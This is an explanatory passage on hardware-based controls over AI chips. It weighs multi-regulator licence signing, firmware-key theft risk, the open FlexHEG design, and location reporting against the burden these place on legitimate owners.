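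This answers the objection that the mechanism is secret better than the objection that it is dangerous. A thief who obtains a signing key can misuse it even if everyone knows how the mechanism works. Petrie would reduce the risk by requiring signatures from several regulators. If any two of three were enough, a thief would need two keys, and no single regulator could stop a chip by refusing to sign. Requiring all three would make forgery harder, but any one regulator could then shut chips down by refusing to sign.

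Having several regulators would not protect against theft of the manufacturer's firmware key, which could let an attacker replace the whole licensing system. That risk already exists, because chips such as the H100 accept firmware signed by their manufacturer. Requiring a licence adds the risk that a chip will stop working without an attack, for instance because the regulator's office is closed or its computers have failed.

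The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* goes further in trying to earn other countries' trust. It proposes controls that several governments would agree on, with a fully open design that any of them could inspect and hardware that could resist tampering even by states. Publishing the design would help attackers look for mistakes, but Rohlf expects a capable state to obtain the code anyway. It would also let a foreign buyer check what the controls can do, though the buyer would still have to trust that the chips it received matched the published design and that the governments holding the keys would keep to the agreement.

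Location checks carry less of this risk. A stolen key might let someone send false reports, but a chip that only reports its location has no licence to expire and would keep working. Honest owners would still bear some of the burden. Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the remote access rules, but he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help those customers get approval.
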